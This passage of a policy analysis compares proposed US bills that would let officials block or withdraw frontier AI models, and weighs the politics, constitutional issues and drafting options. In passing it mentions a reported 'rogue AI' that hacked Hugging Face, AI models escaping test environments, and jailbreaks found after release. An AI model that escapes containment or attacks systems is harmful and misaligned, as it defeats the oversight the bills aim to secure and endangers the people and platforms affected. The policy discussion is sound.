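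The analysis also interprets "loss of control", one of the incidents developers must report, as covering any escape from a test environment, and recommends that Congress say so explicitly. Kelley (2026) reported in August, in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, that Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, wanted to add rules on containing models and was pressing for a September committee vote.

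Trahan released a revised bill in November. According to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, it still lets the government block dangerous models and relies on independent auditors. The July text would have overridden state laws on transparency, auditing and incident reporting, but the revision leaves stronger state laws in place. The bill has lost its Republican sponsor, at least for now, though Trahan says talks with Obernolte are continuing.

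### Powers over release and powers over deployed models

Most of the other proposals focus on release. Intervening then is right for open-weight models and disrupts fewer users, but a power to block releases does nothing about a jailbreak that someone finds after 200 million people have started using the model.

The SAFE AI Act would cover both situations. Rep. Sara Jacobs's office announced it on 19 November in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), and the three sponsors had a discussion draft by 4 December. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the current bills. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal use or release, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The Secretary would also get emergency power to halt models almost as soon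 as the law passed, although most of the bill's other measures would take 18 months to start.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get the government's approval before releasing an advanced model. Such a licensing law would also apply to deployed models if it let the regulator suspend or revoke an approval.

Senate Majority Leader John Thune has been negotiating an AI bill with Commerce Committee Chair Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a September Reuters report that they were considering requiring developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could also block the release of certain unsafe models, and companies could challenge its decisions in federal court. The senators had not settled how much power the government would have, and they disagreed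 about who should run the tests.

Two older proposals penalize developers for skipping a government review. The *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, a July 2026 bill from Sen. Warner's office, would require a developer to give the National Security Agency access to a frontier model at least 21 days before release. Operators of critical infrastructure, such as water utilities, could test the model against their own systems. A developer that failed to give the agency access on time would have seven days to withdraw the model and hand over access, or face a fine of at least $100,000 a day. A developer that met the deadline could release the model whatever the agency found, and following the agency's guidance would be voluntary.

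Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a similar condition in 2025. According to ARI's *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation*, developers would have to submit information to the Department of Energy before deploying an advanced system. LegisLetter's *S. 2938* gives the fine for noncompliance as at least $1 million a day.

| Proposal | What it could stop | Trigger | Who decides | Speed or review | Status in early December 2026 |
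|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Deployed models | A covered incident has occurred | Secretary of Homeland Security | Immediate order; five-day reconsideration; D.C. Circuit | Introduced in July |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Deployed and unreleased models | Imminent catastrophic risk | Secretary of Commerce | Immediate order; hearing; court review of final order | Introduced in July; Trahan revised it in November |
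| SAFE AI Act | Deployed and unreleased models | Unacceptable danger, or an emergency | Secretary of Commerce | Emergency power almost at once; most measures after 18 months | Discussion draft |
| MONITOR Act | Releases | No government approval | New regulator in the Commerce Department | Approval before release | Introduced |
| Senate talks | Releases | Government judges the model unsafe | Not settled | Challenge in federal court | No text when Reuters reported in September |
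| Secure A.I. Development Act | Releases without the required access | Developer skips the 21-day access period | Attorney General, after a referral | Seven days to withdraw and comply | Text published in July |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Releases without a submission | Developer does not submit information | Department of Energy | Daily fines | In committee since September 2025 |

### What changes in January 2027

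Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027. Any bill that has not passed by then lapses, and its sponsors must reintroduce it. Democratic committee chairs will be able to schedule votes that Republican chairs postponed. Cruz, for instance, cancelled a committee session on AI before the August recess.

President Trump can veto any bill Congress passes, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both houses. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, expects this to favour light regulation, because the administration has said it prefers a light touch. That prediction is uncertain because the same administration took two of Anthropic's models offline, so it may not object to a law that lets its officials issue withdrawal orders. Trump has more reason to veto a bill with an exclusivity clause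 that binds the President.

Whether to override state law could be just as hard to settle. The Senate draft would override state AI laws, while the three newest bills would leave stronger ones in place. In a September letter published by ARI (2026), a coalition that includes Consumer Reports and Public Citizen asked senators to preserve stronger state laws and have the government set mandatory safety standards. The president created a task force to sue over state AI laws, so he may refuse to sign a bill that protects them.

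A bill therefore needs Republican support. The AI Kill Switch Act and the SAFE AI Act each have at least one Republican sponsor, so their prospects in the new Congress in January are better than their chances in the current one suggest. If the new Democratic majority were narrow, about 16 Republican senators would have to join the Democrats to override a veto, and no AI bill has yet had that much Republican support.

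### Whether officials should have this power

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is the best-known industry supporter of a blocking power. In June 2026 he proposed that the government should be able to block unsafe models before deployment, after tests by independent auditors, according to Leodex's *Anthropic CEO Amodei proposes government authority to block risky AI models*. His proposal concerns release, so it does not commit him to supporting a power to withdraw a model that customers already use. A large developer can also afford audits more easily than a new competitor can. Still, Anthropic would itself be subject to the power he proposes, which makes his support a real concession.

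A stronger argument is that officials already withdraw models without a clear legal power, and a statute could make them follow a set procedure. Maldonado, who objects to governing AI "by ad-hoc ultimatum", wants written notice, a chance to respond, fixed deadlines and an appeal, so that officials cannot shut a company down on verbal claims. With a statute, a developer could at least point to published conditions that officials had failed to meet, which Anthropic could not do in June. Under Justice Jackson's categories from the steel seizure case, a President's power would be at its lowest if he ignored a procedure that Congress had written.

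But a statute restrains officials only if it stops them from using other powers to get the same result. The FRONTIER Act tries to do this, but it has the loophole already described. The AI Kill Switch Act has no exclusivity clause, so a Secretary of Commerce who could not show a covered incident could still improvise by sending an export-control letter.

**Political misuse.** The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch* points out that the Trump administration would decide when to use the switch. An administration could threaten to shut down a chatbot because it dislikes the answers or because the company behind it has criticized the administration. The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic, which a California judge found retaliatory, gives this fear some basis.

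Supporters can reply that the Pentagon did this without a shutdown statute, and that a good statute would make retaliation harder to hide. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary would have to publish final orders, report them to Congress and defend the evidence at a hearing. This argument is weaker for the AI Kill Switch Act, under which the official who issues the order also decides the petition against it and can reject it by doing nothing.

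Officials may misjudge the danger of a jailbreak and needlessly cut off millions of people. If access is worth $1 a day to each of 200 million users, as assumed earlier, a 45-day provisional order would cost them $9 billion, nine times the property damage that counts as catastrophic under the FRONTIER Act. At 10 cents a day, it would cost them $900 million. Both bills reduce this risk by allowing partial orders.

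**Lost investment.** Maldonado describes the uncertainty since June as a "standing risk premium" on American AI. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) raises a similar concern about businesses that build on a model the government can shut down. Investors already face that risk, though, because the June order showed that officials will act without a new law. A statute with a high threshold and short deadlines would probably reduce the risk, but a vague one could increase it, since officials who doubt their legal authority may hesitate and a clear power would remove that doubt.

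### Free speech and due process

Supporters of a withdrawal power will cite *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), in which the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a law requiring TikTok, an app with about 170 million American users, to leave its Chinese owner's control or lose the American services it depended on. The Court assumed without deciding that the law raised a First Amendment question, then applied a fairly lenient test because the government's main reason, preventing China from collecting Americans' data, was unrelated to what people said on the app. It also accepted the government's prediction of future harm without requiring proof that China had already misused the data.

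The ruling supports the view that Congress can end a very popular communications service in its existing form for national security reasons, and that it can act on a risk before anyone has been harmed. A risk-based trigger like the one in the FRONTIER Act is therefore constitutionally possible.

The Supreme Court's TikTok decision gives much less support to an order against an American developer. The law it upheld depended on control by a foreign adversary and let TikTok continue under a new owner. Congress had studied the company for years and named it in the statute, whereas a withdrawal order would come from one official, perhaps over a weekend. The Court also stressed that its decision was narrow. Most importantly, an order to withdraw a model because of its answers is based on content, and courts usually apply a much stricter test to such orders.

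It is still unclear whether a model's answers are protected speech. At an early stage of the Character.AI case, the Florida judge declined to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. If other courts treat it as speech, the government's best precedent may be *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001). In that case, a federal appeals court agreed that computer code is speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order addressed what the program did and not what it expressed. That reasoning fits working attack code well, but it doesn't cover the letters, essays and holiday plans that a full withdrawal would also stop.

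A court that saw a withdrawal order as a ban on speech would also demand prompt review. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a film censorship scheme because the censor did not have to go to court quickly and prove its case. The FRONTIER Act's bar on reviewing provisional orders is vulnerable for the same reason. The Act allows a claim that section 8 itself is unconstitutional, but perhaps not a claim that a particular order is unconstitutional. Letting a judge consider both claims from the first day of an order would remove most of the problem.

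Due process is an easier objection to meet. The government may act first and hold a hearing afterwards if the danger is urgent and the hearing comes soon enough. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Court upheld a law that let inspectors close a mine immediately if it endangered the public. A mine owner could ask for temporary relief, and the government had five days to answer. The AI Kill Switch Act also gives the department five days, but a request it doesn't answer counts as refused, so the company might never receive a reason. Requiring a written answer would make the bill easier to defend in court and add very little work for the department.

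### The choices for a drafter

A law could let officials order a withdrawal after a model has caused harm, or once it has been shown to pose a risk. A trigger based on harm is easier to apply and harder to abuse, because officials have to point to something that happened. But it comes too late for the most serious dangers. If an attack on a water utility has to kill 10 people before officials can act, they will be too late to save those people. A trigger based on risk lets officials act before the harm occurs, but it relies on a prediction that they can exaggerate.

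The best version would probably require officials to show an independent tester, in a demonstration that others can repeat, that the jailbreak works, that it produces an attack capable of serious harm, and that other available tools do not do so as easily. Maldonado proposes a public rating system for jailbreaks, like the one security researchers use for software flaws, to give "severe risk" a fixed technical meaning. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* adds that shutdown procedures need testing before an emergency, since a well-defined trigger is of little use if the shutdown fails.

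The power to order a withdrawal could go to an agency or a judge. An agency can act faster and already has technical staff. A judge may know nothing about AI, but the President cannot dismiss one. As the Canary Institute's analysis notes, in June 2026 the Supreme Court ended the protections against removal that had made some agency officials more independent. A new commission would therefore give less protection from presidential pressure than it might have a few years ago.

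The two options work well in sequence. Congress could let the Secretary order a model offline for seven days and require a judge's approval for any longer period. A week should be enough to test the main evidence. If officials couldn't persuade a judge by then, the model would go back online.

If a withdrawal order has an expiry date, officials must justify it again to keep it in force, and a developer that has repaired its model can plan for its return. But an order could lapse while the model is still unsafe, so the FRONTIER Act allows renewal on new findings. The AI Kill Switch Act needs an equivalent provision.

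Congress also has to decide whether the shutdown power should expire. A fixed end date, perhaps after five years, would make legislators reconsider thresholds that technical progress may have made useless. But the power could then lapse when officials needed it, as the Defense Production Act lapsed in autumn 2025. A mandatory review with no automatic expiry would avoid that risk, although Congress finds reviews easier to ignore than deadlines.

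**Compensation.** The Constitution probably does not require the government to compensate a developer for a short withdrawal. The Supreme Court denied compensation to the owners of gold mines closed during World War II, and in *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002) it held that a 32-month ban on building was not automatically a taking of property. Neither the AI Kill Switch Act nor section 8 of the FRONTIER Act provides compensation.

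Paying developers for their losses would make officials think harder before acting and would spread the cost of a false alarm among taxpayers. But a developer that lost $137 million in revenue a day would lose about $1.9 billion in two weeks offline. Officials who expected the government to owe that much might hesitate even when the danger was real, and a company that released an unsafe model would receive public money. Congress could instead pay only when a court finds that the officials had no reasonable basis for the order. This would compensate developers for orders issued out of spite or carelessness, but not for orders issued because their safeguards had really failed.
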